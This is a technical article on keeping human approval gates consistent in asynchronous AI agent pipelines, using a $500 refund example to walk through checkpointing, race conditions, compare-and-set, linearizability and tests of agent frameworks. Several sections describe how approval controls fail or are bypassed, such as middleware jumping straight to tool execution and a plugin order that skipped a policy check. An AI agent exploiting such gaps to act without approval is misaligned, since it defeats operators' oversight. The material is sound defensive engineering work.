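# Keeping human oversight decisions consistent in asynchronous agent pipelines

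## How an approval gate pauses and resumes an agent

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent stops until a person, who may be acting under delegated authority, approves or rejects an action it has proposed. The agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and the surrounding software carries it out by calling tools, which may look up an order, send an email or move money. Most steps need no review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division for people who build agents, recommends letting read-only operations run freely and reserving stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders, because reviewers who see every action soon approve without looking.

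A person may take hours to answer an approval request, and keeping a process running that long is wasteful and fragile. The software therefore usually saves its state, ends the process, and continues in a new one, perhaps on another machine, once the answer arrives. The request, decision and action then happen at different times and in different places, and the decision exists only as stored data and messages until the software acts on it. These can be lost or misdirected, so a payment can go through after a manager rejects it, even if the manager judged well and nobody tried to bypass the gate. Researchers in distributed systems, the study of programs that cooperate over unreliable networks, worked on such handovers for decades before AI agents existed, and many of their results apply to approvals.

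### A $500 refund

Suppose a customer complains to an online shop that a $500 coffee machine arrived broken. The shop's support agent reads the order and proposes a full refund. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds of this size, so the run (the whole task from complaint to closed ticket) has reached an approval gate.

The runtime, the software that executes the agent's steps, now saves a checkpoint from which a paused or crashed run can continue. The checkpoint holds the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, and the proposed refund with its amount and order number. The runtime also creates a decision record, which shows whether the request is pending, approved, rejected, expired or withdrawn, and sends the manager a notification with a link. The process can then exit. A process that is executing a run is called a session, and one run may take several sessions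 over several days.

Four hours later the manager reads the message and clicks "approve". A web server receives the click, updates the decision record and starts a new session. The new session loads the checkpoint, finds the approval and sends the payment service a request to put $500 on the customer's card. The change in the outside world, here the $500 arriving on the card, is called the effect. The service that carries it out, here the payment service, is called the receiving service.

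A rejection can stop the refund only if it reaches the right component before the payment service accepts the request. After that, the shop can only ask for the money back. This acceptance is the refund's commit point, which *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of how agent frameworks enforce approvals and cancellations, defines as the moment past which the tool cannot revoke the action on its own. Khan's examples are handing over an e-mail for delivery and the request that captures a payment.

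Working systems follow much the same sequence. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe commercial software in which agents use 85 tools. Before each call, the system works out a risk level, which goes up a step if, for instance, the action has no undo path or touches more than ten records. Above a threshold, the system suspends the call, saves a snapshot of its parameters, sends an approval request and executes the call only after approval. The snapshot fixes what the manager is approving, such as a specific amount for a specific order.

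### Three ways to store the pause

The refund could run on any of several current products, which differ mainly in where they store the paused state and what resumes the run.

LangGraph, an open-source framework, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are ordinary functions. A developer creates a gate by calling `interrupt()` inside a node. According to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, this call raises a special exception. The runtime catches the exception, saves the graph's state under an identifier called the `thread_id`, and waits indefinitely. It saves the state through a component called a checkpointer, which is normally backed by a database in production. To resume, the application invokes the graph again with the same `thread_id` and a value such as true or false, which becomes the result of the original `interrupt()` call.

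When an agent resumes, the node restarts from its first line rather than the line where it stopped, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If the refund node e-mails the customer and then asks the manager for approval, the customer gets the e-mail twice. LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the interrupt, or to make earlier ones idempotent, which means that repeating them changes nothing further. Putting side effects after the interrupt is only a partial remedy, since a node that pays and then fails before it completes may pay again when the runtime retries it. LangGraph also matches answers to questions by position alone, so if a node asks several questions and their order changes on the second pass, it can attach the manager's "yes" to the wrong one.

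AWS Step Functions, a workflow service, stores the paused workflow's state itself. According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, when a workflow reaches a step that must wait for a response, the service generates a task token, passes it to an outside program and pauses for up to a year. The workflow resumes only when someone returns the token by calling SendTaskSuccess or SendTaskFailure. The developer can also set a heartbeat interval, and the step fails if the service receives no heartbeat within that time. If the step times out, the service generates a new random token.

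In the worked example in AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, SendTaskSuccess means that the reviewer answered, even if the answer was a rejection. The reviewer gets an e-mail with an Approve link and a Reject link. Both links carry the same token and lead to SendTaskSuccess. Only a line of text in the output differs, and a later step in the workflow branches on that text. A developer who connected the payment directly to the task's success would pay out after a rejection too. The links also work without a login, so anything that opens one, including a mail scanner, counts as the reviewer. AWS's guidance for agents has a separate approval application hold the credentials instead. LangChain also distinguishes a response from an approval when approvals are handled in an outside system. The value that restarts the graph shows only that the operator came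 back, so the node should look up the job's status in the outside system.

The third design stores nothing on the server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents call tools on other machines. In the previous version of MCP, the server issued a session identifier that tied the client to one server instance (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026), servers commonly handled approvals by holding a connection open and keeping the half-finished call in memory while a person decided. The pause was lost if a proxy closed the idle connection or a routine software update killed the process.

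In the current version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the call immediately with a reply containing the questions for the user. If the server needs it, the reply also includes `requestState`, an opaque string containing the context for continuing. The client collects the answers and resends the original call with the answers and the unchanged string. This is an independent request, and any server instance can handle it. Because the string passes through the client, a server that relies on it for authorisation must verify cryptographically that nobody has altered it. The server should also check that the string comes from the same user, belongs to the same request and has not expired.

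These checks do not prevent the string from being used more than once. If the refund call arrives twice with the same valid string and the same "yes", two server instances with no shared storage can each verify it and issue the refund. The specification leaves it to the server to enforce single use where that matters, as it does for a refund. Enforcing it across instances requires a shared record of what has already happened, which the pattern otherwise makes unnecessary.

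Real deployments combine these designs, and the parts can then last for different lengths of time. Caldeira built a demonstration in which a LangGraph agent pauses through `interrupt()` while the MCP server's signed string stays valid for five minutes. LangGraph would keep the agent's checkpoint for as long as the manager needed. If the manager took four hours to approve a refund, the new session would load the checkpoint and present the approval, but the server would refuse it because the string had expired. The server would fail closed, meaning that it refuses an action when it cannot establish that the action is authorised. This protects the money, but the customer would not get the refund. Caldeira separates the two roles in much this way, with the checkpoint giving the user continuity and verification on the server making the action safe.

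### What can go wrong between machines

Three facts about networks and processes account for most of the trouble.

Messages can arrive late, more than once, out of order, or never. If a manager clicks "approve", then changes her mind and clicks "reject", the rejection may reach the server first. A phone on a poor connection may send the same click twice.

Other machines can observe a session only through its messages, so they can't distinguish a slow session from a dead one. A crash, an overloaded processor and a cut cable all produce the same silence. Engineers therefore set a time limit after which the system treats a silent session as dead, even though it may still be running. AWS warns that if an agent on its AgentCore service waits for a reviewer in the wrong way, it stops answering health checks, and the service ends the healthy session after 15 minutes of unanswered checks. It does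 more damage if a system starts a replacement and the old session then recovers, because both sessions then hold the same checkpoint and the same approval.

Finally, a missing reply does not show whether the action happened. If the new session sends the refund request and the connection drops, the request may never have arrived, the payment service may have crashed before acting on it, or the service may have paid and only the reply was lost. In all three cases, the session gets no reply. The customer may receive $1,000 if the session tries again, and may receive nothing if it does not.

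The same doubt arises when the approval is sent in. According to AWS's reference page *SendTaskSuccess*, that call returns the same error, TaskTimedOut, whether the token has expired or somebody has already closed the task. If an approval application sends the manager's "yes", gets no reply, tries again and receives this error, it cannot tell from the error whether the first attempt worked or the request had expired. A March 2024 bug report, GitHub's *Call StepFunction SendTaskSuccess once then got* (2024), describes a single call that returned this error although the task eventually succeeded. The maintainer who replied thought the service itself might be at fault, but the cause is unclear. The report is only an anecdote, but it is a reason not to treat an error message as proof that nothing happened.

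In all of these cases, the programs run as their developers wrote them. They stop, stall and restart, and their messages aren't always delivered correctly, but none of them sends fabricated information. Even these mild failures are enough to break an approval gate.

### What an operator expects of the gate

A manager who sees "waiting for your approval" takes for granted a good deal that few products promise. Khan turns these expectations into four conditions:

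1. While the run waits for a decision, none of its gated effects happens.
2. A rejected effect never happens.
3. Each effect happens at most once, even if the run resumes and repeats steps from before the pause.
4. Once the system has reported that a run was cancelled or timed out, no further effect of that run happens.

The test in each case is whether the agent passes the commit point during the pause. It can keep computing, and even prepare the full refund request, without breaking any of the conditions. It must not take any gated action during the pause, whether that lasts four hours or four months.

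Khan notes that these conditions follow from feature names, vendors' documentation and practitioners' advice, and that no vendor has published them as a formal specification. LangChain, for example, describes interrupts as a way to pause "graph execution", which a reader will naturally take to mean the whole graph. Khan gives the example of an operator who writes "require approval before issuing a refund", meaning that no refund happens until the operator agrees, however the runtime schedules its tasks. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks and found none that met all the conditions.

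A framework's developers could fairly object that they never promised to meet these conditions. LangChain, for example, states openly that nodes restart from the beginning. Khan accepts the objection, describes the problem as a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves each project to decide whether a given gap is a bug or a design choice. The shop loses its $500 either way, but if the conditions are only implied, the shop itself must check whether its gate meets them and build whatever is missing.

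All four are safety conditions, which require that something bad never happens. A violation occurs at a definite moment that can be found in the log, such as when the money moved during the pause. A liveness condition requires that something good eventually happens, here that somebody decides on the refund and the system carries out the decision. A log that ends before then cannot prove a liveness violation, because the missing step might still happen later. The distinction matters in practice because a gate that blocks every action forever satisfies all four safety conditions.

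Khan deliberately leaves liveness out of the contract because it depends on the person and the surrounding system as much as on the gate. Designers usually replace "eventually" with a deadline. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* documents a service whose approvals can wait for months. In one of its examples, an expense claim waits seven days before the workflow reports a timeout. Another sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow*, a sample design for Amazon's cloud, automatically rejects the request if nobody decides within 24 hours. Both the timeout and the automatic rejection are safe because no payment is made if nobody responds. Approving requests by default would make the first condition worthless.

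Safety and liveness conflict whenever the facts are uncertain. After the lost payment reply, leaving the refund alone is safer, but the customer may need the agent to try again. A deadline keeps the request from waiting forever, but the manager can then approve it at about the same time as the system automatically rejects it. Engineers call this a race, because the outcome depends on which event comes first and nothing in the design fixes the order.

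### Timeline of the refund and its races

1. **10:00.** The agent proposes the $500 refund. If the model requested other actions in the same step, a parallel branch may carry one of them out while the refund waits.
2. **10:00.** The runtime saves the checkpoint and creates a pending decision record. A crash between the two writes leaves a request with no run behind it, or a run that waits for an answer nobody will give. Any effect that came before the pause may happen again on resumption.
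3. **10:01.** The notification goes out. It may get lost or arrive twice, and if the manager's deputy receives it too, two people can answer.
4. **10:01 to 14:00.** The run waits. Meanwhile the customer's bank may reverse the original charge, so that the approval, when it comes, is stale: its grounds have changed before the action takes effect. A time limit may also run out, by one machine's clock and not yet by another's.
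5. **14:00.** The manager clicks "approve". The click may cross with a rejection from the deputy, with a repeat of itself or with the automatic rejection at the deadline.
6. **14:01.** A new session loads the checkpoint. A duplicate message may start a second one, and the session from the morning may still be alive. Each of them can find the same approval.
7. **14:01.** The session reads the decision record and sends the request to the payment service. Between the reading and the payment the manager may withdraw the approval, or the session may stall for an hour and then carry on as if no time had passed.
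8. **14:02.** The payment service accepts the request and the money moves. This is the commit point. A cancellation that arrives now is too late, even if the manager's screen reports that the run has stopped. A request that reached the payment service by some path around the gate would also take effect here, with no check at all.
9. **14:02.** The reply travels back and the session marks the refund as done. If the reply gets lost, or the session crashes before it writes the result down, a retry may pay the customer a second time.

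## Recording one decision when several answers arrive

An approval request can get more than one answer. The refund notification may go to both the manager and her deputy, who may disagree. One person can also answer twice. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a framework for personal agents that shows each request as buttons in a Telegram chat and again on a web page, with both linked to the same waiting action. If the shop uses an outside approval product, the product reports the manager's click through a webhook, an HTTP request that one service sends to another when something happens. Senders commonly repeat a webhook when they get no acknowledgement, so the shop may receive one click twice. The deadline may also pass while the manager's "approve" is in transit.

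A repeated answer should change nothing, but when answers differ, the pipeline needs a rule for choosing one, and every component has to act on the same choice. Whether they do depends on how the servers write to the decision record.

### A rejection that goes missing

Suppose each click reaches whichever web server is free. The server reads the record, writes the answer if the record is still pending, and starts a session to pay if the answer was "approve". The deputy clicks "approve" and the manager clicks "reject" within the same second.

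| Step | Server with the deputy's "approve" | Server with the manager's "reject" | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "pending" | | pending |
| 2 | | Reads "pending" | pending |
| 3 | Writes "approved" | | approved |
| 4 | Starts a session, which pays $500 | | approved |
| 5 | | Writes "rejected" | rejected |
| 6 | | Shows the manager "refund rejected" | rejected |

Suppose a manager rejects a refund while her deputy approves it, and both of their servers read the record before either writes to it. If the deputy's server writes first, it pays the customer, and the manager's server then overwrites the approval with a rejection, which is what an auditor will later find. If the manager's server writes first, she sees "refund rejected", but the deputy's server then overwrites her answer and pays. Database engineers call this a lost update. Reading the record again just before writing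 shortens the gap between the read and the write, but another write can still happen in that gap.

Agent frameworks have the same fault in the state that their steps share. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 bug reports from 13 frameworks and attributed 783 of them to how developers had wired their workflows together. One recurring kind is the unreconciled concurrent write. In their LangGraph example, parallel workers write to a field with no merging rule, and one result silently replaces the other. Keeping the refund decision in such a field creates the race shown in the table.

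### Writing only if the record is still pending

The usual remedy is compare-and-set, a single indivisible operation that writes a new value only if the current value is the expected one, and reports whether it wrote. In a relational database it can be one statement:

```sql
UPDATE decisions
SET status = 'approved', answer_id = 'a7'
WHERE request_id = 'r42' AND status = 'pending';
```

The database returns the number of rows it changed, which is one or zero. Here are the same clicks in the same order:

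| Step | Server with the deputy's "approve" | Server with the manager's "reject" | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "pending" | | pending |
| 2 | | Reads "pending" | pending |
| 3 | Writes "approved" if still pending: 1 row | | approved |
| 4 | Starts a session, which pays $500 | | approved |
| 5 | | Writes "rejected" if still pending: 0 rows | approved |
| 6 | | Shows the manager "already approved by your deputy" | approved |

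The manager may dislike the outcome, but she now has an accurate account of it. Both early reads still returned "pending", but this did no harm because neither server relied on them when it wrote.

A server must start the session only after its own write has succeeded. If it crashes between steps 3 and 4, the request stays approved but no session carries it out, so a background job has to look for approved requests with no session. That job may mistake a slow session for a missing one, which is one reason the payment itself must be protected against being made twice.

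The `answer_id` column lets a server check whether its write succeeded when the database's reply is lost. Suppose the deputy's server writes "approved", the connection to the database drops before the reply arrives, and the server tries again. The second attempt changes zero rows, which is also what would happen if the manager's answer had been recorded first. The server can tell the two cases apart by reading the record. If it finds its own `a7`, the first attempt worked.

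Khan (2026) proved in *Resume Means Resume*, a further study of how frameworks pause and continue, that a system needs some such identifier if it has to support both retries and deliberate second answers. Suppose a pause has already received "approve", and "approve" arrives again. It may be a network duplicate, which should do nothing. It may also come from a developer who wants to run a fresh branch from the same point with the same answer, and then the action should happen again on the new branch. If nothing in the messages distinguishes them, the server can't tell which case it is in. A server with fixed rules will treat both cases the same way and be wrong in one of them. A server that chooses at random will be wrong at least half the time in at least one. The proof doesn't apply if the system forbids one of the cases. An approval gate can reasonably do that by allowing one decision per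 request and requiring a reviewer who wants a second one to open a new request.

Khan also tested how LangGraph handles a changed answer by sending True and then False to the same paused checkpoint. The graph continued with True both times. LangGraph had stored the False durably but never read it. The result was the same in five releases and on all three storage backends. LangGraph deliberately replays the recorded answer, which makes repeated messages harmless but also means that a changed answer has no effect. Keeping the first answer is a defensible policy for a refund, but it is a problem that the person who answered "no" gets no sign that the answer was ignored.

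### Why the record must be linearizable

Compare-and-set works only if the storage beneath it behaves like a single record. If two data centres each hold a copy and each accepts writes, the deputy's approval can succeed in one while the manager's rejection succeeds in the other.

In *Linearizability*, Herlihy and Wing (1990) defined the property that rules this out. An object is linearizable if each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its call and its reply, and the results are the same as if the operations had run one at a time in the order of those instants. Formally, a history H is a sequence of calls and replies, and a <_H b means that the reply to a came before the call of b. H is linearizable if each unfinished call can be given a reply or dropped so that every process sees the same calls and results as in some sequential history S that obeys the object's rules,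 with <_H ⊆ <_S.

For the refund, the definition means that when the two clicks overlap, either may come first, but exactly one can find the record pending. It also means that once the manager's screen has confirmed a change, every read that starts later must reflect it. This second requirement comes from the condition on order, which weaker guarantees lack. Sequential consistency, for example, requires a single order that preserves each process's own sequence of operations, but that order need not match real time. The manager could withdraw an approval at 13:30 and see the confirmation, and another session could still read "approved" at 13:31, because the system may place that read before the withdrawal.

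Herlihy and Wing also proved that linearizability is local, meaning that a system is linearizable if each of its objects is. A shop can therefore spread its decision records over many database servers without coordinating one request with another. But locality doesn't combine operations on two objects into one step, so a gap remains between reading the record and paying.

### Expiry and withdrawal write to the same record

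Recording expiry as a write is safer than having each server compare the time with the deadline when it opens the record, because the servers' clocks may disagree. At the deadline, a timer job uses the same compare-and-set operation as a reviewer to try to change the status from "pending" to "expired". If the manager's approval is recorded first, the timer job changes nothing; if the expiry is recorded first, the manager sees that she is too late. The outcome may still depend on a few milliseconds, but all the components agree on what it was.

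If the timer job enforcing a 14:00 deadline runs late, an approval at 14:03 can still succeed. To prevent this, the write that records the approval can also check that the deadline has not passed by the database's clock, so the only remaining timing error is that clock's inaccuracy.

The interface should treat a late answer differently from a lost one. According to *Persistence (Advanced)*, part of the documentation for the TanStack web application libraries, a retry helps only after a transport failure, and developers should not offer one for expired or stale batches of answers. When an answer about the refund arrives after expiry, the interface should offer a new request, which also shows the manager the current facts.

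The system must let the agent withdraw a pending request if the customer drops the complaint, and let the manager withdraw an approval she has already given. Her withdrawal can race with the session that is about to pay, so before paying, the session should mark the approval as used with its own compare-and-set. Only one of the two writes can then succeed. The payment service is still a separate system, however, and *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that a service can apply a change after its approval is no longer valid and report success, unless it verifies the approval in the same atomic step as the effect.

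### Which answer should count

A compare-and-set on "pending" records only the first answer. It takes one write and finishes as soon as anyone responds, which suits interchangeable reviewers. The drawback is that the fastest reviewer decides, so a deputy may approve after a glance while a manager who would have refused is still reading the order history.

The rule becomes riskier when the answers come from different kinds of authority. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools. In one product, DeepSeek Harness, plugins examine a proposed action in turn until one answers without passing it on. When the plugin that asks the operator came before the one that applies company policy, the operator's approval ended the sequence, and a prohibited edit went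 through with no policy check.

The opposite rule, known in policy engines as deny-overrides, is that a rejection always wins. Xia and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of servers, in which any one validating check can block a change. The rule has the technical advantage that the order of messages doesn't matter, since "approve, reject" and "reject, approve" both end in "rejected". But a rejection only wins if it arrives before the commit point, and the session can't detect whether one is still on its way. To give the manager a real chance to overrule her deputy, the shop would have to hold every approved refund for perhaps ten minutes, including those nobody opposes, and the customers would have to wait. The rule also lets any single reviewer block everything.

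A shop may instead require two approvals, as many firms do for large payments. The record must then count people, because if it counts messages, the manager can release the money alone by double-clicking. If it stores only a total, two servers can both read 0 and both write 1, and the refund stays stuck although two people have approved it. Storing one row per request and reviewer, with no duplicates allowed, prevents both errors. The two approvals must also be for the same proposal. If the manager approved $500 and the deputy approved a revised $450, neither amount has two approvals. Santos-Grueiro describes a related mistake, in which a check combines a live approval for an old version of a ticket with the current version number from another approval, since revoked. Both pieces are genuine, but no live approval covers that change at the current version.

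Requiring two approvals delays decisions, and some requests will expire. Suppose each reviewer answers before the deadline with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If there are two reviewers and the first answer is enough, 99% of requests get a decision. If both must approve, at most 81% can be approved in time. Adding a third reviewer and accepting any two approvals raises that ceiling to 97%, but interrupts three people. The independence assumption is optimistic, since reviewers tend to be away on the same holidays. The shop would also still have to choose between the other rules, because it needs one for when one reviewer says "yes" and another says "no".

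### Old copies of a decision

Databases often keep replicas, copies on other machines that take some of the reading load. A replica usually lags briefly behind the primary copy, but an overloaded one can fall minutes behind. The effect of this lag depends on whether a recorded decision can later change. If the first answer is final, a lagging replica can show "pending" after the primary has a decision, which only makes the session wait longer. The replica can't show an approval that never existed. If someone can withdraw or overrule an approval, the replica may still show "approved" after the manager has seen her withdrawal confirmed, and a session that relies on the replica will make the payment.

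Reviewers' permissions carry the same risk. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores access rights for Google services such as Drive and YouTube, and calls the danger the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new content. If the system checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before his removal, Bob can read the content added after he lost access. The same problem would arise in the shop if it took away the deputy's right to approve refunds, the agent then filed the $500 request, and a server with an old copy of the permissions accepted the deputy's click.

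Zanzibar's remedy is a token called a zookie. When Charlie saves the new content, the application obtains a zookie that encodes a timestamp and stores it with that version. Later checks on the content include the zookie, and Zanzibar must use access data at least as recent as its timestamp. Most reads can then come from nearby copies, because the access data need only be as fresh as the content it protects. The shop could attach such a token to each refund request, so that checks would always take the deputy's earlier removal into account.

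A check that uses a token from 10:00 can miss an approval withdrawn at 13:30. Zanzibar evaluates permission at the latest snapshot when content is being changed rather than read, and the last check before a payment needs to do the same. A compare-and-set on the primary copy does this, because the write fails if the approval is no longer there.

If a system must return only the current decision, a network fault can leave it unable to answer, whatever its design. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved this in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and the result is now called the CAP theorem. Suppose a fault splits the machines into two groups that cannot exchange messages. The manager withdraws her approval through the first group, and the system, which must stay available, completes the write. A session then asks the second group for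 the decision. Those machines have not received the withdrawal, so if they must answer, they answer "approved". A system that may lose messages therefore cannot guarantee both linearizable data and a reply from every working machine, where an error message or a request to try later does not count as a reply.

During such a partition the gate must either wait or risk acting on an old decision. Many replicated databases limit the waiting by letting the side with a majority of the copies continue, so only sessions cut off on the minority side stop. Waiting is the easy choice for the refund, because the customer has already waited four hours for a manager and another ten minutes does little harm compared with paying out on a withdrawn approval. The choice is harder for an agent that shuts down a failing machine, because delay also does damage. Its operators may prefer to authorise a narrow emergency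 action in advance and accept that a late withdrawal might not reach the agent.

### Matching each answer to its action

LangGraph matches answers to questions by position, so a correct decision can reach the wrong action. Suppose a node asks about a $50 voucher if the customer is a loyalty member, and then about the $500 refund. The manager approves the voucher, but the customer's membership lapses before the node restarts. On the second pass, the refund question comes first and receives the voucher's "yes". LangChain now lets developers attach a schema to a question so that LangGraph rejects answers of the wrong type, but this can't help here because both questions take a `true` or `false` answer.

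Matching each answer to its question by identifier avoids the mistake. In SemaClaw, the runtime assigns a unique identifier when it suspends an action. A single component shared by all sessions uses that identifier to route the reply, so several agents can wait at once. Strands Agents, another framework, also matches each response to its interrupt's identifier. Since the release described in LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4*, a LangGraph application can answer questions from parallel branches together, submitting each answer under its interrupt's identifier.

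LangGraph's support for multiple interrupts is incomplete. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* reports an issue filed by a LangGraph maintainer. LangGraph does not store a separate identity for each interrupt, so if a node has two pending interrupts and receives one answer, the whole node runs again. In January 2026, the maintainers closed three bugs in the routing of parallel interrupts and merged a partial fix for single interrupts, but the general issue was still open as an enhancement request in July 2026.

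Identifiers also fail when two components keep different lists of them. Kim (2026), in *@ai-sdk/langchain HITL interrupt fails to match tool calls in dual streamMode*, reports a bug in an adapter that connects LangGraph to web interfaces. The adapter recorded a tool call in one index and looked for it in another. When the lookup failed, the adapter generated a fallback identifier, and the user saw an approval card that was not attached to any tool call. This is one developer's report, and Kim submitted a five-line fix. It would have been safer for the adapter to report an error when it found no match.

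### Rejections in Deep Agents

Xia and colleagues tested what happens to an answer after it arrives. Their November 2026 study covers five agent products and a main sample of fourteen independently written plugins. The part on approvals uses Deep Agents, LangChain's ready-made agent software, with scripted model outputs and operator replies, so the results do not depend on random variation in a model's output.

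LangChain offers two kinds of review. Batched review prompts the operator about all the tool calls from one model turn together, before any of them runs, and records a rejection only as a message in the conversation. A router, the code that chooses the next step, must then detect the message and withhold the call. Per-call review prompts the operator where each call executes and applies the answer there. The researchers combined both kinds with three routes to the step that runs tools and three operator responses (approval, rejection and none), for 18 workflows. On the normal route, the router worked as intended. On the other two, middleware, extra code inserted between the agent's steps, jumped directly to the tools either before or after the review.

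| Route to the tools | Batched review: violations | Per-call review: violations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Direct, before review | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Direct, after review | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A violation means that the call ran before the operator's response was applied to it. When the jump came before the review, the call ran in all three workflows without anyone being asked. In the violation after review, the call ran even though the operator had already rejected it. Deep Agents' own approval option sets up batched review, and it reproduced that failure in both processes tested.

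The researchers wrote the middleware that made the jumps, but LangChain documents the jump as a supported feature, and a user had reported the same bypass in September 2026. A deployment without such middleware would not have the problem. Because the researchers chose their cases to expose differences, the counts show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. The weakness is that only the router checked the rejection, even though it had been delivered. If the step that runs the tools reads the decision record itself, it finds the rejection whichever route led there.

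The same study also tested whether answers reach the right request. When the researchers rebuilt the agent with the same checkpoint store and the same `thread_id`, the pending call survived and the matching answer took effect. When they sent an approval for one thread's request on another thread, both requests stayed pending. That outcome is safe, but the shop can't rely on it. If its application keeps the "current" thread identifier in a shared variable, a second customer's run can overwrite it, and a bare `true` meant for the first refund will resume the second. The answer should therefore carry the request's identifier, and the server should compare it with the pending action before resuming it.

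The pending work was lost when the checkpoint store was empty. If the shop keeps its decision records in a separate database, the manager can then approve a refund even though no run is left to carry it out, and her screen will show "approved" while the customer waits. A job that regularly looks for approved requests without a matching checkpoint would find these cases, and a person could then restart the refund as a new request.

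## Actions that run beside a paused approval

An agent often requests several actions at once, and the runtime runs them in parallel to save time. If one of them needs approval, the runtime suspends the branch that contains the approval, but other branches can continue. An action in one of those branches may change something in the outside world while the manager is still deciding.

Suppose the shop's agent decides on the $500 refund and starts two branches. One asks the manager for approval and pays if the manager agrees. The other e-mails the customer to say the refund is on its way. The shop doesn't require approval for e-mails, most of which are harmless, but this one is true only if the manager approves the refund.

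### One step in LangGraph

LangGraph runs a graph in steps. According to LangChain's *LangGraph runtime*, the runtime begins a step by selecting the nodes whose inputs changed in the previous one. It then executes all of them in parallel, and finally updates the shared state with what they wrote. Developers don't assign nodes to steps directly. As a contributor to the forum thread *Bypassing Langgraph SuperSteps with Sub-graph* explains, the assignment follows from the graph's edges, so independent nodes with the same parent run in the same step. The refund would go like this:

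| Moment | Approval branch | E-mail branch | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime plans the step | Selected | Selected | Knows nothing yet |
| Runtime executes the step | Calls `interrupt()` and stops | Sends the e-mail | Knows nothing yet |
| Step ends | Waits | Finished | Receives the request |
| Four hours later | Ends without paying | Finished | Clicks "reject" |

The rejection stops the refund, but the customer already has a written promise of $500.

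The manager gets the request only after the e-mail has gone, so a faster reviewer would not have helped. The runtime returns control to the shop's application only at the end of the step, and nobody can submit a decision until then. Khan, whose *Stop Means Stop* is the main study of this problem, saw the same order of events in every framework that failed the test. On LangGraph, Khan also tried five pause lengths from zero to two seconds, with 20 repetitions each, and the neighbouring action ran during the pause all 100 times.

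A check inside the e-mail node would not help either if it relied on the graph's shared state. Nodes can't read each other's updates until the next step, so the check would not detect the pending approval.

### The same test on six frameworks

Khan tested frameworks with small programs that contain no language model, because the behaviour comes from the framework and a model would only have added random variation. Each program places an action with an effect alongside an approval. The action writes to a log when it commits, so the log shows whether it ran before the decision. Khan defined a violation before running any tests and repeated each test in at least three separate environments.

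| Framework and version | What runs in parallel | Did the other action run during the pause? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Nodes in one step | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Nodes in one step | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Steps triggered by events | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Recipients of a message | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Tool calls from one model turn | Yes |
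| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Not tested | Not applicable |

All five implementations with a gate before execution failed the test. Khan left CrewAI out of the count because its review came after a tool had run, so it had no gate to bypass. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five implementations represent four independent designs. These designs rely on similar concurrency libraries, and Khan leaves open whether the designers made the same choice or inherited the same constraint. The same programs also tested cancellation, timeouts and double execution on resume, where the frameworks differed much more.

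Minimal programs like these can show that a failure exists and how it happens, but not how often it occurs in real deployments.

### Which actions waited

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph to find out which actions run despite the pause. Each workflow was a tree of three to eight nodes. One node was an approval gate, one to three had effects, and the rest only read data.

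| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same step as the approval | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval | 0 of 363 |

An interrupt prevents the runtime from starting another step, but it doesn't stop the nodes already selected for the current one. The outcome followed this rule every time, so the large counts show that the rule holds across many layouts, but they don't measure how common each layout is. A user's trace in the forum thread *What is the situation of supersteps in a graph containing interrupted subgraph* also fits the rule. It lists an interrupting node and its neighbour in one step, then the resumption, and only then the nodes that follow.

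Under this rule, a developer can change whether the shop's e-mail waits for the manager without touching the approval. If a developer adds a node that writes a log entry before the e-mail node, the e-mail moves into the next step and waits for the manager. If someone later removes the log entry as clutter, the e-mail goes out during the pause again.

Nested graphs can make one step last much longer. Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* explains that a graph inside another graph runs all its steps within a single step of the outer one. If the shop put its customer messages in a nested graph beside the approval, that graph could presumably send the e-mail, update the account and close the complaint before the manager received the request. Khan's random workflows were simple trees, so this case remains untested.

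### What a pause covers

LangGraph held every action that came after the approval gate. A developer who puts the approval directly before the refund gets what the shop asked for, at least with respect to parallel branches. In every failure, someone expected the pause to cover an action that had no approval before it.

Khan's condition is that no gated effect happens during a pause. Whether the e-mail broke it depends on what "gated" means. If a gated action is one that requires prior approval, the e-mail was never gated and LangGraph met the condition. If the term covers every consequential action in a run that is waiting for a person, LangGraph broke the condition. Khan's example of an operator who wants approval before a refund fits both meanings equally well, and LangGraph can meet that operator's requirement.

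The broad meaning has better support in how people describe these features. LangChain's phrase "graph execution" suggests it, and Khan found no warning in the tested frameworks' documentation that neighbouring actions continue. In a forum thread, *How to handle async manager approval (HITL) while still allowing user interaction*, a developer whose agent must wait for a manager to approve large offers worries that an interrupt stops "the entire agent". The developer wants the customer to be able to keep chatting in the meantime, so even someone who thinks a pause stops everything may not want it to.

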